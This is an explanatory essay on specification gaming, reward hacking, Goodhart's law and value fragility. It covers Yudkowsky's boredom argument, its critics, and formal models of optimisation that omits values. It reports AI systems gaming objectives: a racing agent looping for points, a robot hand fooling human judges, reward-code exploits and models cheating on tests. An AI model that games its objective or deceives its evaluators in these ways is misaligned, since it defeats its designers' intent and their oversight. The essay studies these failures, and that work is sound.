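# Specification gaming and degenerate outcomes when optimising incompletely specified human values

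## What does it mean to specify human values incompletely?

In the Greek myth, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His food turned to gold too, and he starved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, treat the story as one about incomplete description. Midas wanted to eat as well as to have gold, but his wish mentioned only gold. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have the same problem. They must state a goal in a form that a machine can compute, and what they manage to state usually covers only part of what they care about. Researchers study what happens when a capable system then pursues the stated part very hard. The result is sometimes fine, but it can also score very well on the stated goal while being useless, extreme or repetitive.

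An *objective* is the score that a system is set up to raise, and an *optimiser* is the process that raises it, such as a training algorithm or an evolutionary search. *True value* is what the people who set the objective care about, whether or not they can write it down. A *proxy* is an objective that stands in for true value but only partly matches it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds the difference between proxy and true value into a set of small test worlds. In each one, an agent (a program that acts) collects a reward, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures how well it behaves by the designers' standards. Outside test worlds, nobody has written down such a performance function.

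Concern about incompletely specified values predates modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, collected tales in which magic carries out requests too literally. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom that goes on fetching water until it nearly drowns him, and the father in "The Monkey's Paw" wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) expected the same from any machine that acts too fast for people to intervene. He warned that its owners had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

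### Why the description comes out short

One reason specifications of human values are incomplete is that nobody can list everything people care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but would also need penalties for damaging the walls, the electrical sockets and whatever is in the next room. The designer wants something like "move the box, subject to common sense", but no one has managed to write out common sense.

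Other things are easy to name but hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is simple to count, quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and well-being is harder still. Designers therefore tend to include in the objective whatever they can measure. In the worked example, they include only revenue and engagement quality. The total value of all four goods rises at first, levels off, and then drops quickly as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being. This is *over-optimisation*, which means pushing a proxy past the point where true value starts to fall.

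A specification can also be incomplete because its designers did not foresee every situation. Economists have long known that contracts are incomplete in this way, since no contract can specify what should happen in every possible state of the world, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend the comparison to AI. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a system that manages road traffic. Its designers may assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, simply because the possibility did not occur to them, and a sufficiently clever agent might find one.

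### The boat race and its names

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards whatever earned more. Most people take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, so they used the game to measure performance.

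The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them down. It drove in a large circle, timing each pass to hit the targets as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

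Krakovna and colleagues call this *specification gaming*, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. The term became widely used through *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), a master list that merged several earlier collections and was open to submissions from anyone. By 2020 it held around 60 examples. A robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. Amodei and colleagues describe a case from evolutionary search, in which a circuit evolved to keep time became a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

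*Reward hacking* is specification gaming when the objective is a training reward. Amodei and colleagues listed it as one of five practical research problems in 2016, and presented it as a generalisation of *wireheading*, an older term for an agent tampering with its own reward signal. They used "reward hacking" for any clever, easy solution that formally maximises the reward but perverts the intent behind it.

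*Goodhart's law*, named after Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy, is popularly stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Its variants differ in why the measure and the goal diverge. *Proxy gaming* means raising a measurable proxy without raising the true value it stands for, and it can happen without AI. Teachers whose schools are judged on standardised test scores may start teaching to the test, which makes the scores a worse measure of learning. Gross domestic product is a flawed measure of welfare for a similar reason, since it leaves out unpaid care but includes spending on oil spill clean-ups. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) proposes *proxy failure* as a common label for such cases in economics, neuroscience and ecology, and notes that the failure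 is often only partial. A school that teaches to the test still teaches something, so a proxy may still be useful after it has become less accurate.

### Three different failures

These names cover at least three different things, and the differences matter for what anyone can do about them.

Some gaming depends on a fault in the scorer or in the environment. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that exploited faulty physics in its simulator to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together instead of learning to walk. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow (a programming error that lets data spill into the wrong part of memory) in its reward code and uses it to obtain an enormous score. Correcting the physics or the code would stop these tricks from working. Krakovna and colleagues still warn against dismissing such cases as mere bugs, because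 the deeper mistake was a false assumption about the environment, and designers also make false assumptions about the real world.

A measure can also stop tracking its target while every component works. Amodei and colleagues' running example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designer notices that the robot ordinarily uses bleach in proportion to how much it cleans, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn as much reward by pouring bleach down the drain as by scrubbing the floor. Its bleach use is still measured correctly, but rewarding bleach use breaks the correlation with cleanliness. The remedy is a measure closer to the target, such as the dirt left on the floor, although a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

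In Wiener's bottle factory example, the owner programs the factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a vast stock of unsaleable bottles, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. He wanted to produce bottles, but he also wanted to sell them, and the objective left that out. The factory would still ruin him if it had faultless software and perfect sensors, since the bottle count is accurate and production has reached the true maximum of what he asked for.

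Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that an optimiser whose objective depends on only some of the variables in its world will often push the remaining ones to extreme values, because it loses nothing by sacrificing a variable that isn't scored. If wrecking the rest of the room lets the robot deliver its box a fraction of a second sooner, and only delivery time counts, then wrecking the room is an improvement. How generally this holds is debatable. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that extreme values are likely when the objective drives its own variables to unusual levels, but notes that this is less obvious when the objective asks only for some plausible value. As the title indicates, though, some modest-sounding goals, such as minimising variance, can also be dangerous.

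A *degenerate optimum* is an objective's highest-scoring outcome when that outcome is extreme or repetitive and lacks what people valued. The main cause is omission from the objective. Engineers can repair a fault that a system exploits or replace a bad measure, but an objective that omits something people value will have the wrong maximum however well they build the system around it. Much of the philosophical literature is about this problem at its largest scale. In one thought experiment, an agent has almost every human value except boredom, so it repeats its single best experience for ever. The example illustrates *value fragility*, the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless by the right ones.

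Real cases usually fit more than one description. The Lego arm's failure can be blamed on a poor measure of stacking, the height of the red block's bottom face. It can equally be described, as Krakovna and colleagues do, as a specification that omitted two conditions: that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the block line up with the blue one. The boat race can also be described both ways, since points were a poor measure of racing and the objective left out finishing. The software did not need to be faulty, because reappearing targets were part of the game. The result was a repetitive optimum in which the boat went round in circles.

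### Where authors part ways

Researchers define these terms differently. Amodei and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from negative side effects, which occur when the objective omits something like the vase. By their definitions the bleach is a hack and the broken vase is a side effect, though the designer wrote the wrong objective in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues use a broader category that includes simulator bugs, missing conditions, deceived human judges and agents that influence the preferences they are meant to satisfy. Krakovna's earlier list, from 2018, included only clear hacks and left out solutions that were just not very good. The bottle factory might not qualify by that standard.

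Recent usage is looser still. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) uses "reward hacking" for any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly, including cheating on tests. He extends the term to supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and receives no reward in the usual sense. For example, he includes a pneumonia-detection model that learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Anyone comparing rates of gaming between current models has to check which of these definitions each author used.

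Attitudes to specification gaming also differ, depending on what one is building. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a designer of learning algorithms can take it as a good sign, because the algorithm found a way to do exactly what the objective specified. The same inventiveness produced Move 37, the surprising play that helped the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in the second game of their match. They see a spectrum from that move to the flipped Lego block, with no objective test that separates the two ends. The difference is whether the specification was right. Better algorithms therefore make the specification matter more, since a weak learner may never find the intricate solution that a small mistake allows, and so end up closer to what its designer meant.

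### Objectives learned from people

People can often recognise a good result that they could not have described in advance. Developers therefore show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict those preferences. The reward model's prediction then serves as the objective. This is the usual basis of *preference training* for language models, which are programs that write by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Preference training adjusts a language model until it produces text that people, or the reward model in their place, rate highly.

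A reward model is still a proxy. It learns from human judgements, including mistaken ones, and it may predict badly for outputs unlike any that people rated. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera. To the person judging the video, it appeared to be holding the ball. More feedback can correct such an error once somebody notices it.

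Developers often also penalise the language model for changing too much during preference training. They keep a frozen copy from before that training, the reference model, and subtract points according to how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the copy's. This is the *KL penalty*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who devised the measure it uses of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a reward model happens to give high marks to any answer that opens with a compliment. Training would then push every answer towards a compliment, unless the penalty for moving so far from a reference model that rarely begins that way outweighed the extra marks. A heavier penalty leaves less room for gaming, but also less room for improvement. The penalty limits how hard training pushes on the proxy, but it cannot supply a quality that the raters never judged unless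 the reference model's writing already had it to some extent.

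## Why might an agent with almost all human values repeat one experience for ever?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes an agent that works correctly but lacks only boredom among human values, and so replays its best experience for ever. The experience might be one that anybody would be glad to have once. The agent would rate the billionth replay as highly as the first, because none of its values counts against repetition.

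### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky offers the essay as a conclusion and not as a proof. He says that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Put in order, his reasoning is roughly this:

1. Human value has many parts, and a mind can have most of them without having the rest.
2. Several of these parts are essential: a future that lacked any one of them would be worth almost nothing. Boredom is one.
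3. A powerful mind that lacked only boredom would spend the future replaying a single optimised experience.
4. A mind that lacks an essential value will not acquire it later, either by reasoning or because the value is useful.
5. Valuable things come about only when something that values them acts to produce them.

He concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morals in detail, including the standards by which people revise their morals.

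People find the fourth premise the hardest to believe, because they expect a superintelligent machine to notice that replaying one moment for ever is a mistake. Yudkowsky answers that it would be a mistake only by a standard the machine does not have. His usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that always picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips. However intelligent it becomes, it has no other standard by which to criticise that goal.

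The fifth premise is aimed at readers who expect a future without human values to be alien but splendid. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand. But he thinks the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, so there is no reason to expect such a universe from an agent without that wish.

Yudkowsky gives two other examples of a fatal omission. One mind has a nearly complete description of the feelings people enjoy, but not the idea that those feelings should be about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. This is a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that can give any experience to a user floating in a tank. Such a mind could also end up repeating itself even if it could get bored, because a mere feeling of novelty could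 relieve its boredom. The other mind values everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last case is possible.

People do not mind every kind of repetition. Yudkowsky points out in a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), that nobody wants to tire of breathing, or of forming beliefs from evidence. He suggests that some activities are too basic to vary, and that others, such as thinking, are so general that they leave endless room for variety. People want novelty in the activities between these extremes, and he counts such an activity as new, roughly, if it can teach them something they have not yet learned. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever is repetition even if the pixels change colour slightly each time. If a new shade of pixel were enough to satisfy an agent's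 boredom, the agent could still produce nearly the same future as one with no boredom. Specifying the right notion of novelty is therefore a separate problem from including boredom at all.

### How far the argument generalises

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support, because the premises are only that some omissions are fatal, and Yudkowsky grants that others are not. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) takes up this gap, citing the researcher Katja Grace's observation that losing boredom, contact with reality or consciousness is a rather specific way for values to be slightly wrong. How worrying the argument is depends on how many parts of human values are essential and how reliably designers capture each one, both of which are unknown. If five parts were essential and designers had an independent 90 per cent chance of capturing each, they would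 miss at least one about 41 per cent of the time. With twenty essential parts, the figure would be 88 per cent.

Yudkowsky has sometimes made a stronger claim. In a passage quoted by Carlsmith, he imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that its value falls rapidly as it is altered. If so, almost any small error would be enough, not just the loss of a whole value. Later in 2024, Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* stated the claim without reference to humans, saying that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

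The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is *extremal Goodhart*, a variant of Goodhart's law. Among familiar options, a slightly wrong measure of value agrees fairly well with the true one, so choosing by it usually gives a good result. Extreme optimisation searches a vastly larger set of options, most of them unlike anything in ordinary life, and there the two measures may stop agreeing. If they become completely unrelated, we should expect the outcome that scores highest on the wrong measure to be about as good as one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing, so the optimised future would be too.

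A person who never got bored might live much like anyone else, since ordinary life offers few chances to replay a perfect moment. The lack of boredom would matter only if they had the power to repeat such a moment at will.

Carlsmith doubts that the reasoning is airtight. It needs a much fuller account of when and why the two measures diverge, and formal models of omitted values provide part of that account. He is also troubled by how much the argument would prove if it worked. Nothing in it is specific to machines, so it should apply between people as well. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experiences for ever, or with living in an experience machine. If they would still think so after reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, get on well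 with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it. Even classical utilitarians might split over exactly which pleasure is best.

Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that each person can trust only their present self, since reading a book or falling in love might alter their values a little. Carlsmith treats this as a reason to re-examine the assumptions. The conclusion could be avoided if human values would converge after enough reflection, but he calls that a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks plenty of people, given such power, would produce far better outcomes than a paperclip maximiser would. If he is right, some differences in values are survivable even under extreme optimisation,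 and it becomes important to find out which ones.

He puts much of the blame on another part of the story, in which a single agent becomes all-powerful and then optimises everything as hard as it can. People have never shared identical values, and they live together partly because nobody is dictator of the universe. But a balance of power would not be enough by itself. If the competing powers want staples, paperclips and thumbtacks, the result still has nothing for anyone who wants none of them.

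### Does any capable agent end up bored?

A direct objection to the fourth premise is that designers may not need to worry about leaving boredom out, because any capable agent will develop it. Boredom presumably evolved because an animal that never tried anything new would miss better food and safer places to live. An intelligent machine also has to try new things to do well at anything.

The standard model of this problem is the *bandit*, named after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine. A player faces two machines and does not know how often either pays. Say machine A pays on 60 per cent of plays and machine B on 50 per cent. Playing the machine with the better record so far is *exploitation*. Playing the other one, in case its record is misleading, is *exploration*. A player who never explores may get stuck on B after some bad luck with A, while one who explores too much wastes plays on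 B.

How much exploration is enough? Suppose the player has come to favour A but wants to rule out the possibility that B is just as good. If B really did pay 60 per cent of the time, the chance that it would show only a 50 per cent record after *n* plays would shrink roughly as e^(−0.0204*n*), where e is about 2.718. Wrongly giving up on a better machine could cost the player something on every later play. Over *T* plays in total, then, the player wants to get the chance of that mistake down to about 1/*T*. Setting the two equal gives

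*n* ≈ ln *T* / 0.0204 ≈ 49 ln *T*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that, in the long run, no strategy that does well whatever the machines' payoffs can manage with fewer plays of the worse machine than a formula of this kind gives, and that some strategies match it.

Logarithms grow very slowly. By this formula, a player who makes ten thousand plays uses the worse machine about 450 times, or 4.5 per cent of the time. Over a million plays the number rises to about 680, or 0.07 per cent, and over a billion to about 1,000, or one play in a million. The player never stops exploring, but by the billionth play the visits to the worse machine are about 20 million plays apart.

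Human boredom is very unlike an efficient learner's search for information. People want something new at a fairly steady rate, even long after they have found a way of living that suits them. An efficient learner stops exploring once the information it would gain is no longer worth the time and resources.

Yudkowsky makes the same reply in *In Praise of Boredom*, without the mathematics. A paperclip maximiser would at first put a lot of its resources into finding better ways to harvest materials and make paperclips. As it found fewer improvements, it would shift resources from searching to manufacture, always using the best method it knew. Evolution gave humans a desire for novelty as a means of exploring, but they came to want novelty for its own sake, much as people enjoy sex while using contraception. Novelty is therefore a *terminal* value for people, whereas for the maximiser it is only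 *instrumental*, a means of making more paperclips.

He also distinguishes exploring from experiencing what is explored. He imagines an alien civilisation in which everyone replays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found, while unconscious programs search for a better one. Their search adds no variety to anybody's life. A sufficiently capable mind might not need to try things if it could predict how they would go.

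One of the two assumptions behind this reply is that searching brings diminishing returns. If, after every discovery, another equally valuable one were just as likely, an efficient maximiser would keep searching at a steady rate. Physics presumably limits how efficiently anyone can make paperclips, but nobody knows whether there is a best possible experience, or how a mind could be sure of having found it. Even without being sure, the mind would settle into repetition once it expected to lose more than it gained by searching further.

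The other assumption is that the world stays the same. In the bandit above, the machines' odds never change, so old evidence stays good. Now suppose that the neglected machine sometimes becomes the better one, on average once in 10,000 plays, and that the player needs about 25 plays of it to notice. Let *s* be the share of plays spent checking. Checking more often wastes more plays, and checking less often means that improvements go unnoticed for longer. Measured in units of the difference between the machines, the average loss per play is roughly

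*s* + (1/10,000) × (25/*s*),

which is smallest when *s* is 5 per cent. The player should go on checking at that rate for ever. A world that keeps changing therefore does give an efficient agent a permanent reason to explore, and to this extent the objection succeeds.

A changing environment still does not bring back boredom. In this example the player is checking a familiar machine for changes, and would check less often if changes became rarer. The mind in Yudkowsky's story also has fixed values, so the experience it rates highest stays the same unless it finds a better one. Rivals or dying stars might force it to keep changing how it gets energy and defends itself, but they would give it no reason to want a different experience. A mind with enough power might also remove those disturbances. The objection is strongest for a future in which many agents keep competing and nobody wins. Such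 a future would contain plenty of invention, but possibly nobody who enjoyed it.

Another reply is that a machine that learns its values from people would also pick up boredom. That would prevent boredom from being left out, so it has no bearing on whether a mind without boredom would regain it.

### Would the repeated future be bad?

The second premise is that the result of the machine's actions would be worth almost nothing, though some people deny this.

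*Hedonists* think that how well a life goes depends only on how good its experiences feel. For a mind without boredom, every replay of its favourite moment feels as good as the first. If the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and one replay is worth *v*, then *n* replays are worth *n* × *v*. Hedonists who accept that values add up in this way can agree with Yudkowsky about what the machine would do and still call the outcome excellent. An early commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to turn into "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

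Other commenters doubted that people care about novelty as much as Yudkowsky. They said that plenty of people love playing Mario Kart thousands of times, or happily win money and status in the same way year after year. Someone replied that these lives vary more than they appear to, and that the same people would find a truly static world unbearable. I don't think the fact that people enjoy familiar activities settles this, because nobody has lived the same hour a billion times.

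A critic of the repeated future might say that the replays add no further experience, because there is only one experience however often the machine produces it. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two brains in exactly the same conscious state. *Duplication* is the view that there are two experiences, while *Unification* is the view that both brains produce a single experience. On Unification, a billion identical replays would contain no more experience than the first.

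Bostrom argues for Duplication, mainly because of what Unification implies about pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no agony, and a hedonist would have no reason to object. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause new pain or pleasure. It would also mean that a person's experiences could stop because their brain had entered a sequence of states that some other brain had already been through. Bostrom found only one explicit discussion of the question in print, by Arnold Zuboff, who favoured Unification.

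If Bostrom is right, the replays are a billion real experiences. That supports the hedonist's case but doesn't complete it, because Bostrom's argument concerns only how many experiences there are. Someone could agree that there are a billion joys and still think that the billionth adds less to the world than the first.

Philosophers defended the value of variety long before anyone worried about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* describes Leibniz's *Theodicy* (1710) as a book about God's goodness, human freedom and the origin of evil. Leibniz defends God partly by arguing that a wise creator would not just multiply the noblest kind of thing. He thought it absurd to fill a library with a thousand fine copies of Virgil, and remarked that Midas was less rich when he had only gold. The Virgil example is less convincing than it first appears, because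 a second copy gives its owner nothing more to read. The proper comparison is with a thousand readings of Virgil, all as enjoyable as the first, and those are not so obviously a waste.

The German philosopher Franz Brentano and his American interpreter Roderick Chisholm held that variety is itself a good. Chisholm (1986) developed the idea in a book on Brentano's theory of value, and Carlson (2016) sets out one of its examples. Suppose looking at a certain painting is better than listening to a certain piece of music. It may still be better to hear the music and look at a painting than to look at two identical paintings.

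If values simply add up, and a painting is worth 10 and a piece of music 8, then two identical paintings are worth 20 and the painting with the music only 18. Anyone who prefers the mixed pair must think that its value is more than the sum of its parts, or that the second painting counts for less than the first. G. E. Moore had already used the word *organic* for wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts' values. Chisholm therefore rejects the addition on which the hedonist's case depends.

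His example falls well short of showing that the repeated future is worthless, however. If variety is only a bonus on top of other goods, the replays lack the bonus but keep all their ordinary value. The total is near zero, compared with what was possible, only if each repetition counts for much less than the one before. If each replay is worth half as much as the previous one, even an endless series is worth no more than two first experiences. If instead the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, a million replays are worth about fourteen first experiences, and the total keeps rising without limit, though very slowly.

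Bostrom's point about pain is an objection to any such discount. If repeated pleasures quickly stop counting, by the same rule repeated tortures should too, and an endless series of identical tortures would be no worse than two, which hardly anyone would accept. Defenders of variety could apply the discount only to good experiences, but they would then have to explain why. They could also judge whole lives or histories instead of scoring experiences one at a time. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suggested something similar, giving a value to "strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday, bananas on Thursday" and none to eating strawberries as such. I find this approach more natural, but it gives up the simple arithmetic that made the hedonist's position so clear.

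*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) lists several ways a rich and peaceful future could go wrong. In one, almost all lives are identical, and each is optimised for well-being. If diversity matters morally, such a future could lose almost all of its value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future full of friendship, art and achievement could instead be a tremendous waste of resources. The paper does not choose between these views.

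They also offer a simple model of how one flaw could ruin an otherwise good future. In it, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future of happy, free clones that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.01 on diversity has an average score of 0.76, but the product is only about 0.008. The model illustrates Yudkowsky's second premise with numbers, but it gives no independent reason to include diversity among the factors, and a hedonist would leave it out.

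The model also does not handle suffering well. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a product of positive factors can never be negative, although it is easy to imagine futures that are worse than nothing. Letting the happiness score go below zero would not solve the problem, because a world of identical tortured minds would score low on diversity, and multiplying by that low score would make the world look almost harmless. Multiplying by variety therefore requires the same special treatment of bad experiences as a discount does.

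Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider moral views on which the achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available. On such a view, some particular arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. How bleak that sounds depends largely on the size of the thing repeated. They suggest that it might be a moment of bliss on a computer as small as a sugar cube, or something as large as a planet with a whole epoch of history. Copies of the planet could each contain more variety than Earth has ever seen. Someone who hates the thought of one endlessly repeated moment need not feel the same about a thousand identical civilisations, each unaware of the others.

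"Almost nothing of worth" can also mean two things. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future against the best one that humanity could feasibly achieve, so a low score may only mean that something far better was possible. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing low-scoring futures as barren or hollow, since our world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Yudkowsky means something harsher, a future so dull and pointless that nobody would mourn its loss. Someone who values variety could accept the milder judgement on the replayed experience and reject the harsher one, because a universe filled with a single repeated joy may fall far short of what was possible and still be better than an empty one.

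## What happens to a value when the objective omits or misweights it?

Russell argued that an optimiser will often sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of when this happens and how much harm it does. In their model, the things people care about draw on the same limited resources, so an optimiser can score higher on its objective by taking resources away from the things the objective omits.

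### A shared budget

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each *attribute* that people care about. Raising any attribute increases true value but also uses more resources, and total resource use cannot exceed a fixed limit. Each attribute has a minimum level. The designer gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the state of the world, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

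Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its floor. To see why, suppose the robot has finished while an uncounted attribute, such as the diversity of a website's content, is still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would free part of the budget, which the robot could use to increase something the proxy counts, such as advertising revenue. The proxy would then go up, since it rises with revenue and does not depend on diversity, so the robot could not have finished.

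The argument does not use true value, so it cannot show that the final state is bad. Whether it is bad depends on how much people lose when an attribute falls to its minimum.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, true value is the sum of four attributes: revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. The squares of the four numbers can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Suppose the lowest possible value of each attribute is zero. The best state possible within this limit has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20.

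Suppose the system starts with 2 of revenue, 2 of quality, 6 of diversity and 6 of well-being. The total is 16, and the squares sum to 80, so a fifth of the budget is unused. A system that optimises only revenue and quality can begin by using the remainder to raise each of them to 3.74, which brings the total to about 19.5 without reducing diversity or well-being. After that, it has to reduce those two to make further gains. If it reduces both evenly, the total rises to 20, the best possible, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy is only at 10 and can still reach 14.1, so the system continues. It finishes with revenue and quality at 7.07, diversity and well-being at zero, and a total of 14.1, which is lower than the initial 16.

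Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn using *sensitivity*, the value gained by raising an attribute slightly, divided by the budget the increase uses. In the example, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start, a small amount of budget does three times as much good when spent on revenue, at 2, as on diversity, at 6. Once both attributes are at 5, it does equal good on either, and every further transfer does harm. Someone who watched only the early part would conclude that the proxy worked well.

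### Whether the parts of value can replace one another

Suppose the designers include well-being and omit only diversity. The system drives diversity to zero, as Theorem 1 requires, and raises each of the other three to 5.77. The total is then 17.3, so people are still better off than they were at 16.

Under this kind of budget, omitting one of *n* attributes from a sum leaves √((*n* − 1)/*n*) of the best possible total. That is 87 per cent with four attributes and 99.5 per cent with a hundred. If human values were like this, they would be very robust to omissions, and having more of them would make them more robust.

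If true value is instead the product of the four attributes, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, the best state is still 5 of each, now worth 625, and the starting state is worth 144. A system whose objective omits diversity acts as before, but the result is worth nothing because one of the attributes is zero.

Economists call two goods *substitutes* when more of one makes up for less of the other, as with tea and coffee, and *complements* when each is of little use without the other, as with left and right shoes. A sum treats the parts of value as perfect substitutes, while a product makes every part essential. One way to build cases in between is to raise each attribute to some power *p*, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* approaches 0 its ranking of states approaches the product's. Omitting diversity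 leaves 87 per cent of the best value when *p* is 1, 65 per cent when it is a half, 37 per cent when it is a quarter and 6.5 per cent when it is a tenth.

Fragility therefore depends on whether the parts of value can substitute for one another, not on optimisation alone. Theorem 1 does not support Yudkowsky's premise that novelty is essential, and someone who regards variety as only a bonus can accept the whole model.

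Designers can also include a value but give it the wrong weight. Suppose the system maximises a weighted sum in which revenue, quality and well-being each have a weight of 1 and diversity has a smaller weight. Under the same budget, the system sets each attribute in proportion to its weight.

| Weight on diversity | Final diversity | True value, if a sum | True value, if a product |
|---|---|---|---|
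| 1 | 5.00 | 20.0 | 625 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 19.4 | 473 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 17.9 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 17.4 | 11 |
| 0 | 0 | 17.3 | 0 |

Giving diversity half its proper weight lowers the sum by 3 per cent and the product by 24 per cent. So a moderate error in the weights need not be disastrous, even when every part of value is essential. The losses are this small because the budget is on the squares of the attributes, so each further increase in one attribute uses more of the budget than the last. If the four attributes only had to total 20, giving revenue even slightly more weight than the others would send the whole budget to revenue.

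### How far true value can fall

With floors at zero, the sum could not fall below 14.1 in the case with two omissions. Theorem 2 concerns losses without such a limit. For any level of true value, however low, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring true value down to that level or below, whatever route the robot takes, provided that a certain condition holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

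The condition is that, for every level *u*, the states within budget and worth at least *u* form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either over budget or worth less than *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for the result. They also give a more intuitive set of assumptions that guarantees it: value and cost are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, raising an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount per unit, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The last assumption combines diminishing returns and rising costs.

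*Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates the role of the floor with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, and the budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone pushes beauty to its floor. If the floor is 0, happiness and the total both reach 4.25. If the floor is −10, the system still pushes beauty all the way down, which raises happiness only to 4.32 and lowers the total to about −5.7. The loss grows without limit as the floor gets lower. Real values probably differ in how low their floors are. Content diversity can't fall below a feed of identical items, whereas well-being can turn into suffering.

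Neth has two opposing objections to the compactness condition. The first is that it's too weak to explain why optimising a proxy does harm, because the theorem applies only if the floor is low enough. With a floor of 0, a world that starts with 2 each of happiness and beauty improves from 4 to 4.25, while one that starts with 3 of each drops from 6 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the second world gets worse.

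Neth's other objection is that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. Suppose true value is *x* + *y* squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by an S-shaped curve. The new measure ranks every state as the old one did, so the system behaves in the same way. But every state within the budget is now worth at least 0, and the set of these states is unbounded because the budget alone sets no lower limit on either attribute. The condition therefore fails, even though the harm has not changed. Neth argues that optimising a proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

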